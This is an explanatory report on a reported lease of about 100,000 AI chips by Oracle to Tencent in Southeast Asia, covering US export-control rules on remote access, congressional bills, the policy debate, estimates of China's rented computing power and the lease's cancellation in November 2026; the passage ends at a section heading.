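Most countries, including Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, were to have a limit on the chips they could receive. The default limit per country was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Tencent's 100,000 chips, if they were H100s, would have used up the allocations of two countries. Oracle could have avoided those limits by becoming a validated end user, a company that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves in advance if it meets security requirements. Such companies had separate allocations, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial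 Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

BIS still did not treat remote access as an export, but it set conditions on the chips. To use the main exception for the United States and 18 allies, the company that owned the chips had to certify how it would rent them out. Without permission from BIS, it could not give companies from outside those countries enough computing power to train a model with 10²⁶ or more operations if the developer kept the model's parameters private. BIS placed no new restrictions on using a finished model through an app or a programming interface.

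None of the 18 allies is in Southeast Asia, so this condition would not have applied to Oracle's chips there, though it would have applied to much of Tencent's earlier lease from Datasection in Japan and Australia. If Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips were all B200s working together at 40% of their rated speed, they could have performed 10²⁶ operations in about three months.

BIS also meant to require a license for sending the parameters of a private model above the limit to another country, but models that developers published openly were exempt. If the 100,000 chips in the Oracle lease were H100s at a single site, they could have trained a model to the limit in about a month, so this part of the rule might have affected Tencent's largest training runs.

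Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce the rule and would replace it. BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026, and for those 18 months companies were unsure which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster. Some provisions restated older BIS guidance that companies might still have had to follow.

### The warning of May 2025

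On the same day, BIS issued guidance about using AI chips to train models for Chinese companies. Under the guidance, a license might be necessary to sell chips to a foreign cloud provider, to change the use of chips already abroad, or to provide services as an American person or company. In each case, this applied to someone who knew that a model for a Chinese customer would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

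The guidance therefore did not prohibit ordinary commercial training. Baker McKenzie (2026) described it as an exception to BIS's historical practice of not broadly regulating remote access. The guidance relied on "catch-all" controls, which apply to dangerous uses even when an item would not otherwise need a license. In practice, it made cloud companies ask more questions, because a provider that ignored obvious signs of military use could not safely claim ignorance.

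### The rule of January 2026

On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security put into effect Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications case by case if a chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X is just under the TPP limit, while the B200 is over both limits.

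The seller has to show that exports will not delay American orders, and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to US customers. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips before they leave the country.

Several conditions concern remote users. The company receiving the chips must screen its customers and keep unauthorized ones from logging in. The seller must give BIS a list of remote users who are in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, or whose parent companies are based there. As in the Diffusion Rule, BIS regulated remote use by setting conditions on the sale of the chips. It could set such conditions only if the seller needed a license.

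BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies buying chips for use outside China. For Tencent, the result was a strange set of options in October 2026:

| What Tencent might do | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy it for a data center in China | License, case-by-case review | License, presumption of denial |
| Buy it for its own data center in Indonesia | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of denial |
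| Rent it from Oracle in Malaysia or Indonesia | No license, in ordinary commercial use | No license, in ordinary commercial use |

Renting was thus the easiest way for Tencent to get a B200. Tencent also had a better chance of owning an H200 in Shenzhen, where US officials would struggle to inspect it, than in Jakarta.

### The rules applied to the lease

The legal analysis below runs in order from the sale of the chips to the finished model. It assumes that Oracle used its own chips in Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore or Thailand.

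1. Nvidia or AMD sells the chips to Oracle. The chips are in the stricter group, but Oracle's headquarters are in Texas, so the sale passes the headquarters test even if a local subsidiary takes delivery.
2. The supplier ships them to the data center. None of the four countries was among those BIS added in 2023. Only the unenforced Diffusion Rule required a license, and BIS did not add separate requirements for the four until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. Vietnam was on the 2023 list, so chips for a site there would have needed a license, with a presumption of approval for an American owner.
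3. Oracle reserves the chips for Tencent but still owns and runs them. A change of use can count as an in-country transfer, but this would have required a license only if the new use was a restricted one, and commercial AI training was not.
4. Tencent's engineers log in from Shenzhen and train a model. Under the opinions of 2009 and 2014, Oracle is supplying a service that BIS does not regulate.
5. Tencent copies the model to China. Only the Diffusion Rule controlled model parameters, and BIS was not enforcing it.

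The second and fifth steps are the weakest because they depend on BIS's promise not to enforce a rule. A company that acted on such a public promise would have a strong defense, though a repeal would have been more secure. The fourth step had firmer support because BIS had held its position for 17 years under four presidents. BIS also described the November 2026 rule as bringing the treatment of remote access closer to the controls on physical shipments, which implies that the two had differed before.

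Some evidence points the other way, including that rule's claims about earlier data centers, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable. BIS had also described the 2023 rule as covering some supercomputing "conducted on behalf of" companies based in China. Taken alone, that phrase might describe a huge cluster that Oracle ran for Tencent. But the phrase comes from a summary, and that reading is hard to reconcile with BIS asking for advice in 2023 on how to regulate rented computing power.

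### Military use and listed companies

Oracle's main legal risk was that Tencent might use the chips for the Chinese military. The 2009 opinion would not have protected Oracle in that case. American companies may not support work on weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence without a license, even if they only provide a service. BIS treats a company as knowing something if it is aware that it is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness when the company deliberately ignores warning signs.

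Tencent's stated plans were commercial, and no account of the lease mentions military work. But a cloud provider usually does not look at what its customers compute, so Oracle would have had to rely on screening Tencent beforehand and on promises in the contract. Subletting, if the contract allowed it, would have made military use harder to rule out.

Some of Tencent's cloud customers could have been on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organizations that cannot receive American items without a license. Remote use alone did not count as receiving an item, but Oracle would have had to avoid sending a listed company any controlled software or technical information. A listing can also be a sign of military work. No account of the lease describes Tencent itself as listed. Tencent also reportedly received roughly 10,000 H200s in China. If those were licensed sales, they suggest that it was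 not on the list, because the January 2026 rule excludes buyers whom BIS bars on other grounds.

The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies it considers Chinese military companies operating in the United States. It added Tencent in January 2025, and Tencent called the decision a mistake. The Pentagon revises the list every year, so the 2025 listing does not establish whether Tencent was still on it in October 2026.

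The lease would have been lawful either way, because the list mainly restricts what the Pentagon buys. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing contracts with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy their products through other suppliers, with some exceptions. American companies may still sell to listed companies, and Oracle would have been Tencent's supplier.

The listing still gave Oracle a reason to check more carefully for military use, and it carried a reputational risk for the company, which sells cloud services to the Pentagon. It also made the lease easier to attack politically, since critics could truthfully say that the Pentagon had called Oracle's customer a Chinese military company.

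### Attempts in Congress to close the gap

Members of Congress had been trying to extend export controls to rented chips for more than two years before the lease became public. The government had authority over exports of chips but not over remote access to them, and the first Remote Access Security Act was meant to close that gap, according to Akin Gump's *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024). The House passed the bill by voice vote on 9 September 2024, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee the next day, according to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 8152*. It expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

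Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, sponsored a new version, which reached the House floor on 12 January 2026. The bill would extend the law, which covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, to remote access, defined as a foreign person's use over a network of a controlled item located elsewhere. The text and debate are in the Congressional Record (*Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

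The definition applies only if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy. The bill would therefore have allowed BIS to require a license for Tencent's lease, but would not have obliged it to. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington, described an almost identical case in the debate, in which a Chinese firm wanted to rent a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data center.

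Members of both parties described existing law in much the same way. Lawler said physical export controls did not apply to remote access, and Gabe Amo, a Democrat from Rhode Island, said the law did not explicitly cover it. Their view matched BIS's own opinions and the law firms' reading, although supporters of a bill have an interest in describing a gap in existing law.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill 51–0, and the full House passed it 369–22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Baker McKenzie thought the Senate might pass it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* lists no step after the bill's referral to the Senate Banking Committee, where the first version had also stopped.

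Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act, on 26 June 2026, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. It would not have stopped the Tencent lease, because reporting was optional and an ordinary commercial lease was not misuse.

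Meanwhile, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported that the administration was preparing its own restrictions. BIS released them in November without waiting for the Senate. It used its existing authority over the chips to require a license for supplying them to data centers that would provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

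## The dispute over renting American chips to Chinese companies

The lease was lawful in October 2026, but members of Congress, companies and analysts had been arguing for years about whether the US should permit such leases. Opponents think the leases undermine the limits on selling AI chips to China. Supporters would rather have Chinese companies depend on machines that American companies own and can switch off.

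### Why this lease drew attention

Tencent's lease was much larger than the best-known earlier ones. The entry for the smallest lease in the table below, by the Shanghai start-up INF Tech, comes from *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

| Customer | Location of the chips | Reported number |
|---|---|---|
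| INF Tech | Indonesia | About 2,300 |
| Tencent, from Datasection | Mainly Japan and Australia | Much of an initial 15,000 |
| ByteDance | Malaysia | About 36,000 |
| Tencent, from Oracle | Several sites in Southeast Asia | About 100,000 |

The lease was also larger than any purchase the US government would reportedly have allowed Tencent to make. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) reports that licenses for Nvidia's H200 were capped at 75,000 chips per customer, while rented chips had no cap.

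Tencent's provider, Oracle, is a large American company that also sells cloud services to the Pentagon, so US officials could put pressure on it much more easily than on a Japanese neocloud. Oracle already served another big Chinese customer, ByteDance, in Malaysia.

The 43% discount in Downing's headline made the lease look worse because many customers could not find chips at all. The low price probably had an ordinary explanation, but a critic could still say that an American company had given a Chinese one a bargain during a shortage.

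The US and China were also in talks over trade and technology. Tan wrote that in 2025 the US had suspended some new export controls under a one-year truce, partly in exchange for continued access to Chinese rare earth minerals. The truce began in November 2025, so its original term was about to end when the FT reported the lease. Both governments had reason to avoid a new quarrel, but US officials also had reason to withhold computing power that they might trade to China for concessions.

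The lease appears to have drawn little public outcry in October. Dina quoted no lawmaker, official or outside analyst, and Downing concentrated on the price. ChinaTechNews came closest to a political judgment, writing that the lease tied China's AI ambitions to American hardware even as trade controls expanded, a point either side could have used. Most of the lawmakers and former officials whose positions are known had stated them months earlier, about offshore leasing or chip sales in general.

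### The case against offshore leases

If the US wants to limit the computing power behind Chinese AI, it makes little sense to block the sale of a chip but let a Chinese company use the same chip over a network. Mike Lawler, the Republican sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls, according to Tan. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to an FT report summarized by TechSpot, and no US rule stopped them from copying those models to China.

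The military argument against selling chips to China applies only partly to leases. Matt Pottinger, a White House adviser on Asia in Trump's first term, told a congressional hearing in January 2026 that selling H200s to China would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. Tan points out that autonomous weapons and battlefield systems need chips on site, but rented chips are good enough to train advanced models and analyze intelligence.

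A Chinese company might also have to share what it makes with its government. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said in June 2026 that a Chinese company anywhere in the world is subject to the Communist Party's national security laws (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). He was defending a decision to block chip sales to Chinese companies outside mainland China, but the same reasoning applies to a model that Tencent trains in Malaysia. There is some evidence of official interest in rented chips. Tan wrote that at least eleven state-linked Chinese organizations had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries, though this doesn't show that they got it. No account of the Oracle lease mentions any plan for state access to the chips or to what Tencent makes with them.

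Opponents also object that leasing helps competitors. Chinese developers that rent American chips may catch up with American models sooner and sell theirs for less. When chips are scarce, leasing them to Tencent also leaves fewer for other customers. Sellers of H200s to China must show that they are not delaying American orders, but Oracle did not have to show this for a lease. The effect on other customers would have been modest, since Oracle delivered about 100,000 chips a month in the summer of 2026. The lease mattered far more to Tencent, because it had reportedly received only about 10,000 H200s in China.

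Some supporters of controls want to use them in bargaining with China. China has less reason to make concessions for a license to buy H200s if its companies can rent better chips in Malaysia. On this view, the US could gain from having the power to restrict rentals even if it seldom used that power.

These arguments have support in both parties. Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons back the Senate version of Lawler's bill, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would only let BIS require licenses, so its backers do not necessarily want a ban.

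### The case for allowing them

Nvidia argues that wide access to American computing power keeps foreign developers using American technology. The company profits from such access, but the Trump administration reasoned similarly for most of 2026. It promoted AI exports, hoping that China and other buyers would come to depend on American products, and it set no general limit on remote use until November.

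A lease gives the US more control than a sale does, because the provider keeps the chips and can end the customer's access. Chinese companies also have to accept the provider's schedule. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* described such drawbacks for developers that wanted to rent Nvidia's newest systems abroad.

Chips that a Chinese company already owns are harder to take back. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department closed a potential loophole that it had created a year earlier and that may have led companies to export advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Freifeld's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* cites an industry source who estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips may have reached those subsidiaries. The department did not require data centers to stop using those chips.

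Tan describes a related argument for waiting to cut off rented computing power. The US could do so quickly if Chinese AI became more threatening, but only once. Acting early would use up that option for a small gain and give Chinese companies more time to find substitutes. The weakness of this argument is that a cutoff only stops future work. If the US had cut off Tencent's lease after three years, Tencent would have kept any model it had already trained.

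Renting chips to Chinese companies might also help American intelligence agencies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer data centers outside the US for this reason. Oracle is an American provider, but it would have hosted Tencent's chips abroad. How much the agencies could have learned from the lease is unknown.

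China could retaliate against a ban. It makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American defense companies need, and it restricted rare earth exports after the US widened its controls in 2025. Southeast Asian governments could object too. Large American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's capacity for five to seven years. Tencent's five-year term was therefore normal for the region.

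Some opponents of controls doubted that any one customer rented enough chips to matter. Tan argued that INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells were enough to adjust an existing frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. This understated what the chips could do even then. China's DeepSeek disclosed that training its V3 model in 2024 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, which are about as fast as H100s. If INF Tech's chips were as fast as B200s, they could have done the same amount of computation in about three weeks. The newest frontier models need far more, but the Oracle lease had 43 times as many chips, so the argument hardly applies to it.

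Tan sets out both cases and concludes that the US will eventually need some limit on cloud access if it keeps restricting China's access to frontier AI. The proposed limit would apply to very large clusters and known risky customers, not to companies that rent servers for video streaming or storage.

### How much Chinese computing power is offshore

Nobody outside the industry knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS gave no figure when it announced its November rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The research group Epoch AI tracks who owns AI chips, but its totals for China leave out rented ones, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

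The most detailed estimate is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the first half of 2026. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by an H100's.

| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
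| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Total | About 2,800,000 | 1,800,000 to 4,800,000 |

By this count, Chinese companies rent about 36% of their computing power, more than they get from any other source. The rental figure comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew random values for the uncertain inputs. The largest uncertainty was ByteDance's cluster at Oracle's site in Johor. The simulation also included a guess at the number of undiscovered rentals.

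King's range is much wider, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The low figure is the sum of rentals that journalists and companies had described, and the high one is roughly all the capacity that anyone could rent commercially. King thinks the true figure is probably near the low end. Even at King's low figure, or at ChinaTalk's central one, renting would raise Chinese companies' computing power by more than half.

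Nick Corvino, writing for ChinaTalk the next day, also arrived at a total of 2.8 million by estimating what Chinese AI services and training runs would need. The match is weak support for the figure because Corvino's total depends on his assumption that 20% of all the chips were working at any moment. The total would be 5.6 million at 10% or 1.9 million at 30%. His method also doesn't count rented chips separately.

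Tencent's lease alone would have equaled about a tenth of ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese rentals if its 100,000 chips were H100s, and more than a fifth if they were B200s.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This is hard to reconcile with the FT's report about Alibaba and ByteDance. The delay between Shenzhen and Malaysia barely affects a training run, since engineers only need to send the data and retrieve the trained model. Two bigger obstacles are slow links between data centers, which Tencent would have faced, and Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad.

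### What a provider can see

Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what their customers compute, partly to protect their privacy, although Tan notes that they have the technical means. They can measure the amount of computing without looking at its content. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits for which the cloud provider would add up each customer's use from billing records, usage data and logs of which chips it assigned to whom:

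operations = top speed of one chip × share of that speed used × seconds in use × number of chips

For example, suppose Tencent had used 25,000 H100s at one site for 30 days at 40% of their top speed. The formula gives about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the limit in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. Oracle could have calculated this from its own records, but it could not have told from them whether Tencent had trained one model or ten, or what the models were for.

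A customer can also hide the total size of a large job by splitting it among several providers or renting through shell companies, so that each provider sees only its own part.

The government also gains little from what a provider knows if the provider keeps it private. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would say. So the argument that leases let the US watch Chinese developers is plausible if an agency has legal power to demand records, but until November 2026 BIS had no general reporting system for rented chips.

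### Whether providers have ever cut customers off

Cutting off a cloud customer is technically easy, and large providers have done it. In September 2025 Microsoft ended some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry, after The Guardian reported that the military was using Microsoft's cloud to store data from mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's data. This supports the claim that a provider can act without inspecting a workload, although a newspaper's investigation prompted Microsoft to act.

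The Oracle case is less clear evidence, because Tencent had probably not begun using the chips. It shows that a provider may cancel a large contract under government pressure, but not how it would treat a customer halfway through a training run. The November rule has had a broader effect. Companies have since delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business by SemiAnalysis's count, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That total does not separate delays from cancellations, or running services from planned ones.

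A provider's willingness to act also depends on how much it needs the customer. Nscale made nearly 75% of its 2025 sales to ByteDance, so refusing ByteDance would have put most of its business at risk, while Tencent would have provided less than 2% of Oracle's expected annual revenue. Nscale is also British, which weakens the claim that the revenue from these leases is American. Nvidia earns money when a foreign provider buys its chips, but the rent goes to the provider.

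### Where customers might go instead

Opponents of a ban warn that it would push Chinese companies toward Chinese chips, but in the short run there are too few of those chips for this to happen on a large scale. David Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. The estimate came from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors tighter controls. A B300 is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the high figure equals about 400,000 H100s, less than half of what ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies rent. Other Chinese chipmakers add to the supply, but Huawei is by far the largest.

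Chinese companies were already short of chips, so a ban could not have increased Huawei's sales much while factory capacity limited its output. A ban could help Chinese chipmakers more in later years by assuring them of customers when they expand. Data centers in other countries might also choose Chinese chips to avoid American paperwork, although China had few to export in 2026.

Smuggling is a more immediate alternative. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is higher than ChinaTalk's figure, but the ranges overlap. Smuggled chips are harder to combine into large clusters, because Nvidia will not service them. A ban on leases would probably increase demand for smuggled chips, but smugglers might struggle to fill an order of 100,000.

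Chinese companies can also rent chips from small cloud companies, and ChinaTalk considers this the least understood part of the market. The most disputed case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Singapore's police said they were also investigating the company. Megaspeed said it complied with the law, including US export controls, and Nvidia said it had found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted the chips.

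If someone moved the chips to China without a license, that was illegal. If Chinese customers only used them over a network for commercial work, the arrangement could have been as lawful as Tencent's lease, as long as Megaspeed did not count as a Chinese company. Megaspeed split off from a Chinese video game company in 2023, but Nvidia said the company had no Chinese shareholders.

The controversy later involved Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 and returned less than two weeks later, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). According to a headline in The Information, his ties to Alice Huang, who has run Megaspeed, had enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. That sum has no known connection with the Oracle lease. Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that Nvidia had complied with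 export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the November rule as the first policy response to the scandal around Huang, which suggests that the Tencent lease was not the only reason for the rule.

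## How the lease was cancelled

On 4 November 2026 the FT reported that US officials had raised concerns about the lease with Oracle and that Oracle had cancelled it. The US government published no order against the lease. Leases like this were still legal that day, but American companies were under growing pressure to limit their Chinese business, according to IANS's *Oracle cancels Tencent AI Chip leasing deal following US pressure* (2026).

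### The Financial Times account

Only two people familiar with the plan described the cancellation, and only one described a visit by Chinese officials to Tencent, according to EconoTimes, which was probably paraphrasing the FT. Reuters could not immediately verify the FT's report, and Oracle, Tencent and the White House did not reply to its requests for comment. Other articles, such as TechNode's *Oracle reportedly cancels $7 billion Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure* (2026), repeated the FT and Reuters reports without adding sources.

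In the version Business Standard published, Reuters wrote that Oracle had bowed to pressure, but the only pressure it described was that officials "raised concerns". That could mean they asked how Oracle screened its customer, or that they told Oracle to drop the deal. None of these accounts names the officials or their department, or gives the date of the conversation. The department matters because BIS could change the export rules, while the Pentagon could affect Oracle's military contracts.

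It is also unclear how the officials learned of the lease. They may have read about it in the FT's first article, published about a month earlier, or Oracle may have told them, as companies sometimes do before a politically sensitive deal.

Tencent's management mentioned on 18 November that prepaid contracts had been cancelled "due to changes", according to the Chinese newspaper Beijing News. This gives the story some indirect support, but the US had announced its remote access rule a few days earlier, so the remark could refer to suppliers other than Oracle.

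### The visit from Guangdong

The FT reported that senior officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, visited the company and asked it to support Chinese chips. The accounts give no date for the visit, so it could have happened before or after Oracle cancelled the lease.

Some outlets described the visit more strongly than Reuters did. Stan wrote that pressure had also come "from Beijing", although the officials were provincial. IANS wrote that the officials had urged Tencent to use Chinese chips instead of foreign technology, which would have been close to asking it to give up the lease. Reuters mentioned only support for Chinese chips, which Tencent could have given by buying more of them while still renting from Oracle.

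The sources do not show that the visit affected the outcome. The FT attributed the cancellation to US pressure on Oracle, and EconoTimes called the American and Chinese approaches "separate interventions". If the visit came first, it might have made Tencent less willing to fight for the lease, but that is a guess.

The officials could have had reasons unrelated to Oracle. Huawei and Tencent are both based in Shenzhen, Guangdong, so the province gains directly when Tencent buys Huawei's products. The national government had also been discouraging purchases from Nvidia since 2025.

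Chinese officials often guide companies through private instructions like this, usually called "window guidance," without publishing a rule. Companies take such requests seriously because they need the government's goodwill for other things. Tencent, for example, needs official approval for each video game it releases in China.

Two weeks later, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said he expected all Chinese AI companies to rely on domestic chips eventually, and its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said Tencent was still adding computing power from Chinese suppliers, Yicai Global reported. The Guangdong officials wanted to hear this, but Tencent had good reason to say it regardless, because the US had just restricted the main alternative to Chinese chips.

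### How a government can stop a lawful deal

Of the methods below, the FT mentions only a direct approach to the company. The others are possible explanations based on Oracle's circumstances and earlier cases, and there is no evidence that officials used them here.

**Warnings.** An official can tell a company that the government objects to a deal. Such a warning has no legal force, but the company may comply because it expects something worse if it refuses. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, had cancelled some shipments to China at the Biden administration's request, weeks before restrictions on those machines took effect. ASML said the Dutch government had also partly revoked an export license, so that case involved a formal decision too.

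BIS can send a single company a letter requiring a license for a particular product, customer or use. The letter binds the company when it arrives, and BIS does not have to publish it. In August 2022 BIS used such a letter to restrict Nvidia's sales of its best chips to China, about six weeks before it issued a general rule. In May 2025 it sent letters to the main suppliers of chip design software, then withdrew them in July after the US and China reached a trade agreement.

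A letter about the Tencent lease would have been harder to write, because BIS did not treat remote access as an export. BIS could have required a license for shipping more chips to Oracle's sites in Southeast Asia, but that would not have stopped Oracle from renting out chips it already had there. It could also have restricted American support for Chinese military intelligence, but only with grounds to suspect such a use. No account of the cancellation mentions a letter.

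**Contracts and approvals.** Oracle is one of four companies that share a Pentagon cloud program worth up to $9 billion. It also needs BIS licenses to send advanced chips to some countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It owns 15% of TikTok's US joint venture, which Trump approved. Oracle could have taken all this into account without officials mentioning it. The Tencent lease was so small next to Oracle's other business that even a slight risk to that business could have outweighed it.

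Giving up the lease may also have cost Oracle little. Renting an H100 cost about $2.35 an hour in March and $2.74 in October, 17% more. If long-term prices had risen as much, Oracle could have rented the same chips to someone else for about $8.2 billion instead of $7 billion. This is only a rough estimate, because the two hourly prices come from different measures. Oracle might also have struggled to find another customer that large in Southeast Asia if Chinese companies were no longer welcome.

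The Information had reported that the administration was preparing to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips. Officials could have told Oracle that the lease would soon need a license, or Oracle could have guessed it from the news. Oracle would then have had a strong reason to stop if it still had to buy the chips, because 100,000 B200s would have cost about $5.4 billion at Datasection's price. If Oracle already owned the chips, it had less to lose by waiting for the rule.

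A private warning is quicker than a rule, and it lets the government object to one customer without deciding how to treat the rest. ByteDance, for example, was also using Oracle's chips in Malaysia, but the accounts of the cancellation mention only Tencent. However, other companies cannot tell what the government will allow, and a company that gives in to a warning has no order to challenge or license decision to wait for.

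### The timing

The cancellation became public the morning after the US midterm elections. Business Standard had posted Reuters' story by 12:39 p.m. in India, shortly after 2 a.m. in Washington. Oracle therefore almost certainly cancelled before anyone knew the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, so their victory can't explain the decision. The administration may have wanted to avoid a dispute over China during the campaign, but nothing in the accounts suggests this.

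Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen later in November, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The approaching meeting gave US officials a reason to leave the lease alone, since blocking it could have annoyed China. It also gave them a reason to block it, since they could offer access to computing power in negotiations. The meeting is therefore a poor explanation for the cancellation, because it would have explained Oracle keeping the lease equally well.

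BIS released its remote access rule eleven or twelve days after the FT's report. It must have been working on the rule before then, so the cancellation cannot have prompted the work. The lease may have made the rule seem more urgent, officials may have opposed the lease because they were already planning the rule, or different officials may have handled the two matters separately. The order of events fits all three explanations.

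### The chips and the money

It is not publicly known whether Oracle had delivered any chips. Tencent had probably not started using them, but Oracle could have installed some without handing them over, or Tencent could have been testing a first batch.

It is also unknown whether Tencent made the upfront payment of roughly $2.1 billion. The FT's report on Tencent's second-quarter cash flow suggests that the company paid at least part of it, but Tencent has not named the suppliers it prepaid.

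If Tencent did pay, the amount Oracle owed it would depend on how much it had used the chips and how Oracle credited the payment. Suppose Tencent had used all 100,000 chips from July through October, at about $117 million a month:

| How Oracle credited the upfront payment | Used up in four months | Left to return |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over five years | $0.14 billion | $1.96 billion |
| Against the first bills | $0.47 billion | $1.63 billion |

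If Tencent had not used any chips, the whole $2.1 billion would have been left. Even then, the contract might have let Oracle keep some of it to cover equipment or buildings it had already paid for.

Beijing News reported that Tencent's management linked the cancelled contracts to possible reversals of prepayments, so Tencent seems to have expected money back from some suppliers. The newspaper gives no amount.

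Tencent had 58.2 billion yuan more cash than debt at the end of June but 13.7 billion yuan more debt than cash at the end of September, mainly because of large purchases of computing power, according to 韦 (2026), in *腾讯三季度资本开支升至814亿元，大额算力预付款拖累自由现金流*. A full refund of the roughly 14 billion yuan it reportedly paid Oracle would have erased that net debt.

If Oracle repaid the money after September, the refund would first appear in Tencent's fourth-quarter results, which the company usually publishes in March. It might be hard to spot among payments to other suppliers. Dolphin Research, a Chinese investment research firm, asked in November how much of Tencent's prepaid computing power involved foreign chips that the US had since restricted. It also asked whether Tencent had prepaid so much in the third quarter because it expected restrictions.

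Oracle's accounts may reveal even less, because the lease was only about 1% of its backlog and a few new contracts could easily offset its removal.

Whether either company owed a penalty depends on the contract and on what US officials told Oracle. Oracle's standard cloud agreement excuses both sides if government restrictions prevent them from carrying out the contract, and it lets either side cancel if the problem lasts more than 30 days. A formal license requirement would probably count as such a restriction, but officials expressing concern in a conversation might not, in which case Oracle could have been in breach. However, a $7 billion lease would normally have its own negotiated terms, which may have let Oracle cancel for regulatory or political reasons.

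If Oracle breached the lease, Tencent could have claimed the extra cost of renting similar chips elsewhere. If prices were 17% higher, the extra cost would have been about $1.2 billion over five years, although cloud contracts usually cap such claims. Tencent might also have had a claim in China, where a 2021 law lets Chinese companies sue those that help carry out discriminatory foreign restrictions against them. Tencent would have had to show that Oracle was carrying out such a restriction, which is difficult when the only known government action is a private conversation.

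## How the November 2026 rule would treat the lease

If Oracle had kept the lease, the remote access rule would have required a US license for it. Tencent has its headquarters in China, and 100,000 H100s would have exceeded the rule's limit by a factor of about 130. Oracle's American headquarters would have helped with only one of the rule's two main license requirements. BIS never applied the rule to the lease, which Oracle had reportedly cancelled about two weeks before the rule took effect.

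The official texts use "super intelligence", or SI, where almost everyone else says AI. BIS, for example, announced a rule on remote access to "advanced super intelligence (SI) chips and servers". The rule covers ordinary AI chips, including some that went on sale in 2020, although researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people.

### The requirement that depends on the customer

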